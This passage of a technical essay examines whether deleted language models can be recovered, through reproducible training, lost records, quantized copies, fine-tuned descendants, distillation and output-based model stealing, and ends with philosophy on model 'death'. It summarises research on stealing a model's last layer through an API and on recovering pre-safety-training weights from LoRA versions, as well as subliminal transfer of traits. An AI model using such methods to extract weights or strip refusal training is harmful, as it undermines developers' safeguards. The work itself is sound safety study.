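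### CertiSum and cheaper reproducibility

RepOps makes every chip round in the same way. CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues developed at the University of Toronto, relies on the fact that many sums in 4-bit training involve no rounding. Products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that they usually add up exactly in the 32-bit format chips use for the total, and an exact sum is the same in any order. In one test on web text, 99.2% of the results were small enough to guarantee that the sum was exact.

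CertiSum runs a quick check on each result to prove that no rounding could have occurred. If the check fails, it recalculates the result exactly with slower methods. It also groups numbers by their position in the whole model, so dividing the model among more GPUs doesn't change the groups.

The team tested it by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an existing model with about 8 billion weights, for another 200 steps. The results were identical on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200 chips, on one GPU and on four, including the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states. In another test, they changed the number of AMD GPUs or the way the work was divided every 40 steps, and the run still matched one that stayed on a single GPU. A version without the exact arithmetic diverged at step 41, immediately after the first change.

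For larger inputs, each step with CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with the same 4-bit software without the exactness guarantee, depending on the model and setup. Compared with ordinary 16-bit training, CertiSum was as fast or up to 1.24 times faster. For smaller inputs, the overhead reached 77.3%.

The experiment was far shorter than Open-1B's run. In the test across manufacturers, each step processed one sequence of 4,096 tokens, so the 200 steps covered about 820,000 tokens, roughly a sixth of what Open-1B processed in one typical step. The test also didn't start from random weights. There is no apparent reason the method would fail on a longer run, but 200 steps might not include a rare operation that CertiSum doesn't cover.

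| System | The result stays the same if | What its developers report | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | Nothing about the configuration changes | Repeated runs that match | About 2% |
| CertiSum | The manufacturer, number of GPUs or division of work changes | 200 steps on an existing model | 11.8% to 60.5% over its own inexact version |
| Open-1B | The type of chip or number of GPUs changes | A full run with hash-checked restarts | 5.2 to 6.8 times ordinary PyTorch's time, without hashing |

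### How big the recipe is

The information needed to retrain a model exactly usually takes up much more space than the model itself. Open-1B's tokenizer has 128,256 tokens, so recording each token in the training stream takes 17 bits. The stream's 400 billion tokens therefore take up 6.8 trillion bits, or about 850 gigabytes, some 264 times the 3.2 gigabytes of finished weights.

Compression narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A language model can compress text because the better it predicts the next token, the fewer bits are needed to record which token came next. At Open-1B's final error, this takes about 3.7 bits per token, or 186 gigabytes for the stream.

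| What a developer might keep from Open-1B | Approximate size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One 256-bit hash for every step | 2.6 megabytes | Less than a thousandth |
| Finished weights | 3.2 gigabytes | 1 |
| Last full checkpoint | 16 gigabytes | 5 times |
| Token stream, compressed by a model as good as Open-1B | 186 gigabytes | 58 times |
| Token stream at 17 bits a token | 850 gigabytes | 264 times |
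| All 809 full checkpoints | 13 terabytes | 4,000 times |

The training data for larger models also takes up more space than their weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which at 17 bits each would take up 33 terabytes, or 41 times the space of the model's weights at 16 bits. A developer who only wants to preserve a model therefore has no reason to keep the recipe instead of the weights.

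A developer could delete a model's weights and its own copy of the training data but overlook a few megabytes of code that would be enough to recreate both. Open-1B's text, for example, came from four public datasets that other people also hold. Anyone with the right versions of them needs only the seed, the code and the lists of files to rebuild the 850-gigabyte stream.

### Searching for lost records

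A training recipe with a few gaps may still be usable if someone can try every way of filling them. Suppose a faulty loader left out one of 1,024 sequences at one step, and the log doesn't record which. There are 2^10 possibilities, so 10 bits are unknown. If this happened at three steps, 30 bits are unknown, and there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, combinations to try.

If only the hash of the finished model survives, a searcher has to complete a full training run to check each combination. If each run took as long as Open-1B's, a million clusters of 48 GPUs would need about 82 years to try them all.

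The search is far easier if the hash of every step survives. The searcher repeats the run up to the first faulty step, tries the 1,024 possibilities for that step alone, and keeps the one whose hash matches. The run then continues to the next faulty step. The total is

3 × 2^10 = 3,072

extra step replays instead of up to 2^30 full retrainings. At 28 seconds a step, Open-1B's usual speed, the extra work would take the original cluster about a day, on top of the 28 days needed to repeat the run.

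Less frequent hashes make the search longer. If the developer had recorded one only every 100 steps, testing each guess could take up to 100 steps, and the search would take about 100 days. In general, if a run has k faulty steps with b unknown bits each, and a hash was recorded within m steps after each fault and before the next one, the search replays at most k × 2^b × m steps. With only the final hash, it takes up to 2^(kb) full runs. Keeping 2.6 megabytes of hashes can therefore shorten a search that would otherwise be infeasible.

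This works for small omissions, but an ordinary run loses much more than 10 bits at a step. Suppose unrecorded timing on the GPUs decided the last bit of just 1,000 of Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights at every step. No one could search 2^1,000 possibilities, and a 256-bit hash of each step would not be enough to identify the right one, because each step would lose about four times as many bits as the hash contains. If the developer destroyed every copy of such a model, its exact weights would be irrecoverable in the information-theoretic sense, even if the data, code, settings and seeds survived.

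### Training that makes its own data

The discussion so far has assumed that the training text is fixed before the run begins. That is true of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of the data for later training is created during the run.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers, so a rounding difference can change the training data as well as the arithmetic. If it changes one word, the model may write the rest of the answer differently and receive a different score.

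Generating identical answers is hard even with fixed weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model can give different answers even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the likeliest token. This happens both on commercial services and on a user's own hardware. One reason is that the software processes several requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that group size shifts a token's probability most when that probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Those are the tokens whose selection is most in doubt, and training usually selects them at random in proportion to their probabilities.

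Reinforcement learning also tends to use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain that the two programs often spread the model over different numbers of GPUs, and so calculate different probabilities for the same answer. Changing only the number of GPUs shifted one model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems by more than 4%. The team made the two programs agree bit for bit by adding partial results in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. According to Rhyner and colleagues, this method adds between 22% and 63% to the running time.

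Developers can now repeat a small reinforcement learning run exactly. *Reproducibility*, a guide to the vLLM software that many developers use to generate answers from models, gives settings that combine vLLM's deterministic mode with Megatron's. The user first has to uninstall a fast program for one of the model's main calculations. The guide's example model has 0.5 billion weights.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by logging every answer the model wrote during training, every score, and the order in which the training program used them. A replay can then read these from the log instead of generating them again, so only the training arithmetic has to be deterministic. At 17 bits a token, a log of 100 billion tokens would take up about 210 gigabytes, and storing it would cost far less than generating the tokens.

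Some training data must be recorded because it can't be regenerated exactly. With human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains on their choices, but the same people would choose somewhat differently if asked again. When a model learns by using live tools such as web search, the pages it read may have changed. Scores from another company's model can't be regenerated once that model has been retired.

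The date is easy to overlook, but it belongs in a reinforcement learning log along with the model, seed, questions and settings. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one of their models inserted the current date into every prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to produce different answers on different chips, but this was because the date in the prompts had changed, not because of the hardware.

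### Ingredients that disappear

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the factors that together determine a trained model, including the code, the data, the random numbers drawn, the software versions and the type of GPU. He argues that publishing everything on the most demanding existing checklist for open models would still not guarantee that someone else would get identical weights. Some of these factors are also lost after the run.

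**Training data.** Court documents unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, two collections of books that made up about 16% of the text in GPT-3's training mix. OpenAI said it deleted them because it no longer used them. Unless another copy exists, nobody can repeat GPT-3's original training, even if OpenAI preserved everything else.

Legal disputes can also lead a developer to destroy data that it may have trained on. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Under the 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, once it had no legal duty to preserve them. The settlement did not require it to destroy any model. The dispute was about how Anthropic had obtained and stored the books, so the settlement doesn't establish which models,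 if any, were trained on those files. If a model was, buying and scanning the same books would not replace the files, because a different edition or a single scanning error would change the tokens.

One missing document can be enough to make re-derivation impossible. Losing a document from Open-1B's data stream would change the shuffle of the file that contained it and shift the boundaries of the windows that followed. An average web page in the main source has about 1,250 tokens. Even a predictor as good as Open-1B would leave about 4,700 bits of such a page unknown, far too many to search. How irreversible the loss was would depend on which hashes survived. Hashes of 19 later steps would contain enough bits to identify the page in principle, so the loss would be only computationally irreversible. A final hash alone has 256 bits, so more than 4,400 bits would remain unknown. It would probably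 rule out every other page anyone has written, but a vast number of plausible pages that nobody ever wrote would also match it.

**Hardware.** Cooper and colleagues explain that the parts of NVIDIA's chips that multiply matrices round intermediate results in undocumented ways that differ between generations. Once the last working chip of a generation fails, anyone repeating a run that relied on that generation would have to imitate it in software. A research project called Hawkeye has worked out the rounding rules for three generations and can reproduce their results on ordinary processors, though much more slowly. Researchers revived ELIZA in a similar way, using a software imitation of an IBM 7094.

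An undocumented rounding rule is probably easier to recover than a lost document, because engineers are likely to consider only a modest number of designs. Someone with the hash of a single training step could test each plausible rule against it. Open-1B avoids the problem by using only operations that the RepOps library can perform identically on different chips. RepOps is proprietary, however, so a future replay depends on someone preserving the version Gensyn used.

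Large training runs often fail and have to be restarted. Meta's engineers restarted the training of OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, by hand at least 35 times. They also changed its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, during the run. They published a logbook, but a replay would need the exact step of each change and the state of the data loader at each restart. Open-1B saves this state as a short record that includes the number of documents used from each source, the position of the random number generator and any half-filled window of text. Without the half-filled window, every later window would begin in the wrong place.

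**Hardware errors.** Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan and ByteDance note in *OpGuard* that hardware glitches can silently corrupt a run and be discovered only much later. The original weights then include the effects of an error that no log recorded, so a replay with correct arithmetic would produce a different file. A step of Open-1B involves about 5 × 10^16 operations, most of them on numbers of up to 32 bits, so a single flipped bit could have occurred in around 2^61 places. A surviving hash would reveal which step went wrong, but replaying that step for every possible place would be infeasible. More detailed records, such as separate hashes for each layer and each GPU, would narrow the search.

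### Whether anyone could retrain a frontier model exactly

No outsider could retrain one of today's leading commercial models bit for bit, because their developers don't publish the training data, the code or the order of the arithmetic. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are little easier to reproduce, because their developers release the weights without complete details of the training.

The developers themselves have a better chance, especially with pretraining. Deterministic training is worth a 2% slowdown because bugs are easier to find when correct runs agree exactly. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing production training runs bit by bit to find bugs, so at least one large developer has an interest in the technique. A laboratory that used deterministic software and kept all its data and logs might be able to repeat a recent pretraining run exactly on the same cluster.

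Cross-hardware reproducibility would cost far more at that scale. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, a 2% slowdown would have added about $2 million, while Open-1B's smallest slowdown, a factor of 5.2, would have added almost $400 million. Developers are unlikely to pay that much just to be able to recreate a file that fits on one hard drive. A method with CertiSum's overhead would be much easier to justify, but its developers have tested it only on short runs of models with up to 14 billion weights.

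The later stages of training are a bigger obstacle. Leading models now go through extensive reinforcement learning with tools, human feedback and scores from other models. No developer has publicly shown that it can repeat all of this for a large model. The successes Hatta describes are much more modest. In 2022, a team reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly by recording the random numbers in the original run and correcting the software where its results varied.

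Therefore, probably no current frontier model could be retrained bit for bit from its recipe, though nobody outside the laboratories can rule it out for a particular model. This may change for future models as the overhead of reproducible training falls. A developer has to choose reproducible training before it begins, because it can't reconstruct an order of additions that it never fixed or recorded. Destroying every copy of a model trained in the ordinary way probably makes the exact weights unrecoverable, even if the developer keeps the rest of the recipe. A developer that trains as Gensyn did must also destroy the recipe to make them unrecoverable.

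## Recovering an approximate model from its descendants and outputs

A developer that has lost a model's exact weights and can't repeat its training bit for bit may still be able to approximate the model if it has a compressed copy, a few fine-tuned versions, or a large archive of the model's answers. Whether that counts as recovering the model depends on how close the result has to be.

### Three standards of closeness

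Approximate recovery means using the surviving evidence to produce a file Ŵ that is very likely to be within some chosen distance of the original weights W:

Pr[d(W, Ŵ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here d is a distance measure, ε is the largest distance that still counts as recovery, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If d counts the bits that differ and ε is zero, the formula describes bit-exact recovery.

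The strictest approximate standard is near-identical weights, where d compares the two files weight by weight, so 0.0101 in place of 0.0100 might pass. The next strictest is the same input-output function, where d compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token, for every possible input. The loosest is similar behaviour, where d compares the models only on chosen tasks, such as answering exam questions or responding to requests they should refuse.

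*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes a similar distinction in research on model theft. A thief who wants "fidelity" needs a model that gives the same outputs as the original on all inputs, while one who wants "accuracy" needs only a model that performs as well on some range of tasks. An image classifier stolen for accuracy might label as many photographs correctly as the original but get different ones wrong.

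Models with nearly identical weights usually compute nearly the same function, unless one of the few errors in the weights is very large. Models that compute the same function always behave alike. However, models that behave alike can compute different functions, and models that compute nearly the same function can have different weights.

### Different files that compute the same function

A tiny network might have two internal units and four weights. Unit A multiplies the input by 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by 3. Unit B does the same with −1 and 4. The network adds the two results, so an input of 5 gives 30 and an input of −5 gives 20.

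If the file lists unit B before unit A, the four numbers are in a different order but every output is the same. Changing unit A's weights from 2 and 3 to 4 and 1.5 also leaves every output unchanged, because the doubling and the halving cancel. These changes are called weight symmetries, and large models have many of them. A layer of 8,192 units, a common size, can have its units in 8,192! different orders, a number with more than 28,000 digits. Recording the original order takes about 94,700 bits.

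The model's answers can't reveal that order, however many are collected. The random starting values don't favour any order, so all are equally likely unless the seed or some other record survives. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the model, since every order works equally well.

On a real computer the outputs may still differ slightly through rounding, because reordering the units also reorders the additions.

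Some developers protect their models with symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave a model's function the same. According to *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026), one earlier method, Merge-Lock, mixes, reorders and rescales a model's weights in this way so that they no longer match those of related models and can't usefully be averaged with them. The hash of the weights also changes, so matching a model bit for bit is a stricter requirement than matching its function.

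### Copies with fewer bits

The simplest approximate recovery uses a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit format, each small group of weights shares a scale, and each weight is rounded to the nearest of about 16 levels. If the levels in one group are 0.01 apart, every weight between 0.005 and 0.015 becomes 0.01. The bfloat16 format can represent about 210 values in that range, so the copy leaves 7 or 8 bits of such a weight unknown.

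Lossless compression suggests that a bfloat16 weight holds about 11 bits of information. If so, a 4-bit copy of Open-1B leaves at least 7 bits of each weight undetermined, or about 11 billion bits in total. No amount of computation can recover those bits from the copy alone.

The copy often behaves much like the original, but small differences add up over a long answer. If the copy picked a different token from the original once in every 100, it would reproduce a 500-token answer word for word less than 1% of the time, although its own answer might be just as good.

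Sometimes the 4-bit file is the original, as with Kimi K3 and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. According to zeromodels' *gpt oss 20b*, a page that offers one of the gpt-oss models in another software format, the blocks that hold most of the model's weights, called "experts", stay in 4 bits even while it runs. Someone who found a 4-bit copy of such a model might have recovered it exactly.

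### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so the new model keeps much of the old one. This is especially true of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that limits the rank, or complexity, of the change to each table of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 change to it takes only 131,072 numbers to describe. Developers often apply LoRA to only some of the tables, and the fine-tuned model contains exact copies of the rest.

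*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several LoRA versions of one model can be enough to recover the original, including the weight matrices that fine-tuning changed. Each version is the original plus a different simple change, so comparing the versions separates the original from the changes. The method doesn't require the training data or the ability to run the models.

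The researchers tested it on an image classifier, an image generator and a language model. The table shows their error scores converted into a typical error per weight.

| Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned versions used | Typical error in one fine-tuned version | Typical error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 5 × 10^−3 | 1 × 10^−8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | 3 × 10^−4 | 1 × 10^−9 |
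| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 5 × 10^−5 | 6 × 10^−9 |
| Mistral-7B, preference training | 8 | 1 × 10^−5 | 9 × 10^−12 |

The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public website where hobbyists share them, so the method works on files that nobody prepared for the test. The Mistral result matters more for safety. Developers often publish a language model only after training it to refuse harmful requests, and assume that nobody can recover the version from before that training. Horwitz and colleagues recovered a model whose answers were very close to that version's.

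If the original was in bfloat16, rounding the recovered numbers to that format would give most of its weights bit for bit, because neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.01 are about 6 × 10^−5 apart, thousands of times more than the errors after recovery. The whole file might still fail a hash check, because a few tables came out less precisely. With the method's best settings on Stable Diffusion, over 95% of the 264 tables reached very high precision, so up to about 13 did not. The descendants also have to be saved precisely enough to record their small differences from the original.

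If a developer deletes a base model but leaves a dozen LoRA versions online, others may therefore still be able to recover nearly all of it, and the developer can't recall the versions that people have downloaded. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a defence for future releases that disguises the weights and adds 0.2% to an image generator's running time. In its tests, the recovery method's estimates stayed far from the original weights even when it had many fine-tuned versions to compare.

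Horwitz and colleagues did not solve the case of full fine-tuning, where every weight can change freely, and thought it was probably the hardest. Even small changes could leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose full fine-tuning moved each of Open-1B's weights by at most three steps of the bfloat16 scale in either direction, with all seven possibilities equally likely. One descendant would then leave about 2.8 bits undetermined per weight, or 4.5 billion bits in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably preserves a good deal of K3, but nobody has shown how to recover K3's exact weights from it.

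Recovery from descendants requires knowing which models are descendants, and public records of this are often missing. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models' weights to test whether they share an ancestor. On their test sets, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly identified three of ten public LLaMA-2 files as related and the other seven as unrelated. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses only the probabilities that models give to chosen texts, not their weights. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's good fit to the parent's training examples, so these probabilities can be used to infer which model came from which.

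### What answers reveal about weights

Users of a model offered only over the internet don't receive its weights, but the answers they get depend on those weights. Carlini and colleagues used this dependence to recover part of several commercial models. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The internal state is a much shorter list of numbers than the list of scores, so the scores follow a pattern that reveals the length of the internal state.

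In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024), researchers recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries, for less than $20. They found that ada's internal state has 1,024 numbers and babbage's has 2,048. They also measured the size of the internal state of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. On open models, where they could check the result, the typical error per weight was between 3 × 10^−5 and 6 × 10^−4, compared with 2 × 10^−2 for random weights.

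The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Earlier researchers had recovered small networks almost completely, in one case nearly bit for bit. Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods don't work on production language models because these models take in tokens instead of continuous numbers, include components the methods can't handle, are far larger, and return scores with limited precision. Nobody appears to have recovered a complete production language model from its answers.

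Carlini and colleagues also proved that a standard language model's answers can never determine its last layer exactly, because other weights would give the same scores. Their method leaves a transformation unknown, and the number of values in it is the square of the internal state's length, or about 17 million for LLaMA 7B. They showed that the scores contain enough information to halve that number, but they had no efficient way to do it. Half of the loss is therefore computationally irreversible for now, and the other half is information-theoretically irreversible.

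The attack also needs a model that is still running. The researchers chose their own prompts and used features that revealed token probabilities or let them adjust the token scores. OpenAI and Google restricted those features after the team warned them. Once a developer has deleted the model, nobody can send it new prompts, and most saved conversations contain only text, without token probabilities.

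Each token of Open-1B's saved output takes 17 bits to record, so it can reveal at most 17 bits about the weights. The file of weights holds about 18 billion bits at 11 bits per weight, so determining it would take at least a billion tokens. The real number would be far higher, because the model picks most words partly at random and that randomness reveals nothing about the weights. A popular chatbot could write a billion tokens in a day, so the archive of a widely used model might well be large enough. But symmetries would still prevent exact recovery, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute the weights from ordinary conversations.

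### Training a student on the old model's answers

Distillation can produce a working replacement without recovering the original weights. It trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain much more information.

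*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitating commercial embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. The researchers trained versions of BERT, a public model from Google, to mimic OpenAI's and Cohere's paid services accurately and cheaply. They also trained one model to mimic both companies' models at once. That model may be useful, but it can't be a recovered copy of either original.

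A distilled model's weights don't have to resemble its teacher's at all. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled models counted as unrelated to their teachers because they had learned similar behaviour without inheriting any weights.

In a 2025 study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can learn traits that its teacher's answers don't show. They made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the preference passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

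Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, training the student a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that the link between owls and particular numbers is a meaningless accident of the weights, and that only a model with the same accidents can pick it up. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model family and 1.3 times in another, as their explanation predicts.

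Later work has weakened the claim that a shared starting point is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a set of small language models with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

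| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The preference also passed between models of different sizes and designs. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) is more cautious than the original finding, stating that researchers observe the effect "most consistently" when both models derive from the same one.

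The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the LoRA change, usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training, and vanished under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning on their smallest Pythia model, so whether it survives full fine-tuning probably depends on the model and settings.

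Skills can also pass on this way, at least in part, which matters more for deletion than the transfer of preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student from the same base model then learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and its accuracy rose to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The student's predictions explained 38% when it learned from the teacher's probabilities and none when it learned from the words alone.

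If a developer deletes a dangerous model, someone with its base model and a large archive of its harmless answers might recover part of the dangerous skill, even if nobody saved any dangerous answers. The evidence for this is limited, because the skills tested were narrow and the models trained on another model's answers always fell well short of that model.

### Retraining to the same score

Someone with no descendants or archive of a deleted model could train a new model of the same size until it scores as well as the old one. This has become cheap for older models. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent $672 to train a model the size of the largest GPT-2, with about 1.6 billion weights, in 24 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019 without its training data, so Karpathy used a newer collection of web pages. His model matches GPT-2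 in size and general ability, but it would not have helped anyone recover the original weights if OpenAI had not published them.

Two models with the same score can give quite different answers. Suppose each gets 800 of 1,000 exam questions right. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one will be right on about 320 questions. If they never miss the same question, the number rises to 400. The score also doesn't measure knowledge of subjects that the exam leaves out, or how readily a model refuses a request.

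Some of the Pythia models share a design and training text and differ only in random choices. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student in a pair of these models could greatly change how much of a preference passed to the student. An ordinary test score would not have shown that difference. They also found that the published versions meant to differ in their starting weights had not used different seeds, so they had to retrain two models themselves.

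Separately trained models differ even more in their weights than in their behaviour. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) averaged the weights of separately trained language models, and the result scored close to random guessing. Averaging often works for fine-tuned versions of one model because their weights are still close together, but the weights of separately trained models are too far apart.

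### How many bits can stay unknown

The number of unknown bits doesn't determine whether a recovered model counts as the original. Given a 4-bit copy of Open-1B, H(W|E) is about 11 billion bits, yet the copy may behave almost like the original. Conversely, the evidence might narrow a deleted model down to two files, one that refuses to help people build weapons and one that doesn't. Only one bit would then be unknown, but a regulator would need to know which file was the deleted model.

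A better measure is the remaining uncertainty about the behaviour of interest. The deleted model's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions contain at most 1,000 bits. If a candidate model has an independent 99% chance of matching each answer, about 81 bits remain unknown. At 80%, about 722 bits remain unknown, and at 50%, the candidate's answers give no information about the original's.

A test of a recovered model has to include questions that nobody asked the original, because a list of the original's saved answers would score perfectly on the old questions but couldn't answer new ones.

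By this measure, a copy rounded to 4 bits usually counts as the same model for anyone who wants to use it. Each weight is close to its original value, and the copy's behavior is close to the original's, even on questions nobody has asked. A historian might accept the copy for studying how the model answered, but not for experiments on its exact weights.

A distilled student is usually a different model from its teacher. If it began from its own random weights, those weights reveal almost nothing about the 18 billion bits in the teacher's. It may agree closely with the teacher on the subjects it was trained on, and much less on others. A student that began from the teacher's own base model is harder to call a different model, because it shares most of the teacher's weights from the start and may pick up traits of the teacher that don't appear in the answers it was trained on.

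A new model trained on the old model's transcripts resembles it less than one trained by querying the old model directly. Developers can ask a running model whatever questions would help the new one most and record the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Transcripts lack those probabilities and cover only what users happened to ask. A model trained on years of customer service conversations might reproduce the old model's manner with customers well, but its answers to a question about chemistry would come mainly from its other training. If the transcripts explain how to make a weapon, however, the new model could learn that from them, and it wouldn't matter to the developer that it was a different model.

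## Whether a model that can be retrained is ever dead

Suppose Gensyn lost every copy of Open-1B and then repeated the whole training run successfully. The new file would have the old file's hash and would give the same answer to every question. This suggests an argument that a deleted model is not dead, in Merkle's sense, while someone could still retrain it:

1. The training recipe fixes the weights.
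2. If what survives a deletion fixes the weights, the information in them is not lost.
3. By Merkle's criterion, a mind that someone could in principle infer from what survives is not dead.

It follows that a model whose recipe survives is not dead. Concluding that a deleted model is never dead also requires the premise that a sufficient recipe always survives.

Calling a model "dead" suggests that it had something like a life, and philosophers disagree about whether any model does. *The Language Trap*, an essay on machine consciousness, reports that Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's research on the question, has estimated about a 15% chance that current models are conscious, and that the philosopher David Chalmers sees at least a one in four chance of conscious AI systems within a decade. Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, holds that language models like ChatGPT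 are not conscious, though she considers some other existing AI systems serious contenders for consciousness. If she is right, a language model can be dead only in the sense that a hard drive can, and the question is whether a file can be recovered.

### Recipes with gaps

A training recipe fixes the weights by definition if it includes the order in which the hardware did its arithmetic, but few developers record that order. The argument therefore works for Open-1B, if its reproducible design holds up over a full replay, but not for models trained in the ordinary way.

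A defender could reply that an ordinary recipe fixes the model's character, which is all that Merkle's criterion requires. But two runs that differ only in rounding usually score about the same, and equal scores don't establish equal character. The looser standard also fails to pick out a single survivor, because a thousand runs of the same recipe could produce a thousand different files with equal claims to be the deleted model. A company replacing a product might not mind. But if the model was a subject with a life of its own, at most one of them could be that subject, and we couldn't tell which from the recipe.

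A recipe sufficient to retrain a model does not always survive. OpenAI deleted book collections used to train GPT-3, so nobody can repeat the original training unless another copy exists. A sufficient recipe would always survive if the ash and smoke of a burned disk counted as a record, but then nothing could ever meet Merkle's criterion for death.

"Never dead" is therefore too strong. What remains is the narrower claim that a model is not dead while its complete recipe survives.

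### Models that nobody has trained

Before Gensyn started training Open-1B, it had chosen the seed, the data and the rules for the arithmetic. If it changed none of them during the run, the recipe fixed all 1.61 billion weights before the first step. In that case, the uncertainty about the weights given the evidence, H(W|E), was zero a month before the file existed, and it would still be zero after someone deleted every copy. Training took 32,000 GPU-hours but added no information beyond the recipe. Similarly, the trillionth digit of pi has the same value whether or not anyone has calculated it or kept a record of it.

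A problem with this argument is that it also applies to models that have never existed. Suppose Gensyn has two recipes on disk that are identical except for the seed. It ran the one with seed 42 and later deleted the weights, but nobody has ever run the one with seed 43. Each recipe determines exactly one file, and either file would take 28 days to produce. If a surviving recipe is enough to keep the first model from being dead, it is also enough for the second. With a 32-bit seed, the same data and code would determine about 4.3 billion models that count as "not dead", although all but one of them have never been trained.

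Each seed yields a single file, so the surviving evidence determines what the seed-43 model would be. Printing every possible file, by contrast, gives no reason to prefer one file to another.

One reply is that "not dead" doesn't mean "alive". A person who was never conceived isn't dead either, because only something that has lived can die. Merkle's definition is about persons, so it presupposes that the person existed. The defender can therefore add the condition that the model must once have existed.

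The reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but the only difference it leaves between the two models is their history, since the information on the disk is equally complete for both. If someone has a duty to bring back the seed-42 model but none to create the seed-43 model, the duty must come from something that happened, such as the developer ignoring the first model's preferences. The defender also has to explain why running one recipe would revive a model while running the other would create one, although the machines would do the same kind of work in both cases. The survival of information can't explain that, so the defender needs some account of how the new file is related to the old one.

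One way to decide whether something counts as information surviving from a model is to ask whether it would exist if the training run had never happened. A backup, a faint trace on a disk, a hash and a saved answer all exist because the weights did. The recipe would be the same if Gensyn had cancelled the run before it started. By this test, if only the recipe remains, no information survives from the deleted model, and the argument fails at its second step.

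### Remains, or any evidence at all

The third step depends on which of Merkle's two clauses one applies. If only a model's training recipe remains, the model is dead under the disruption clause but not under the inference clause.

Merkle's writing suggests that he was thinking of a mind's own remains. The 1992 wording required intact brain structures, and he ties a mind to a particular instance of a brain. He also describes death as the point where the moral obligation to look after a patient ends and the patient becomes "remains". A cryonics company can look after a frozen body. If only the recipe survives, the developer has data and code, which are not the deleted model's remains because they would exist even if nobody had trained it.

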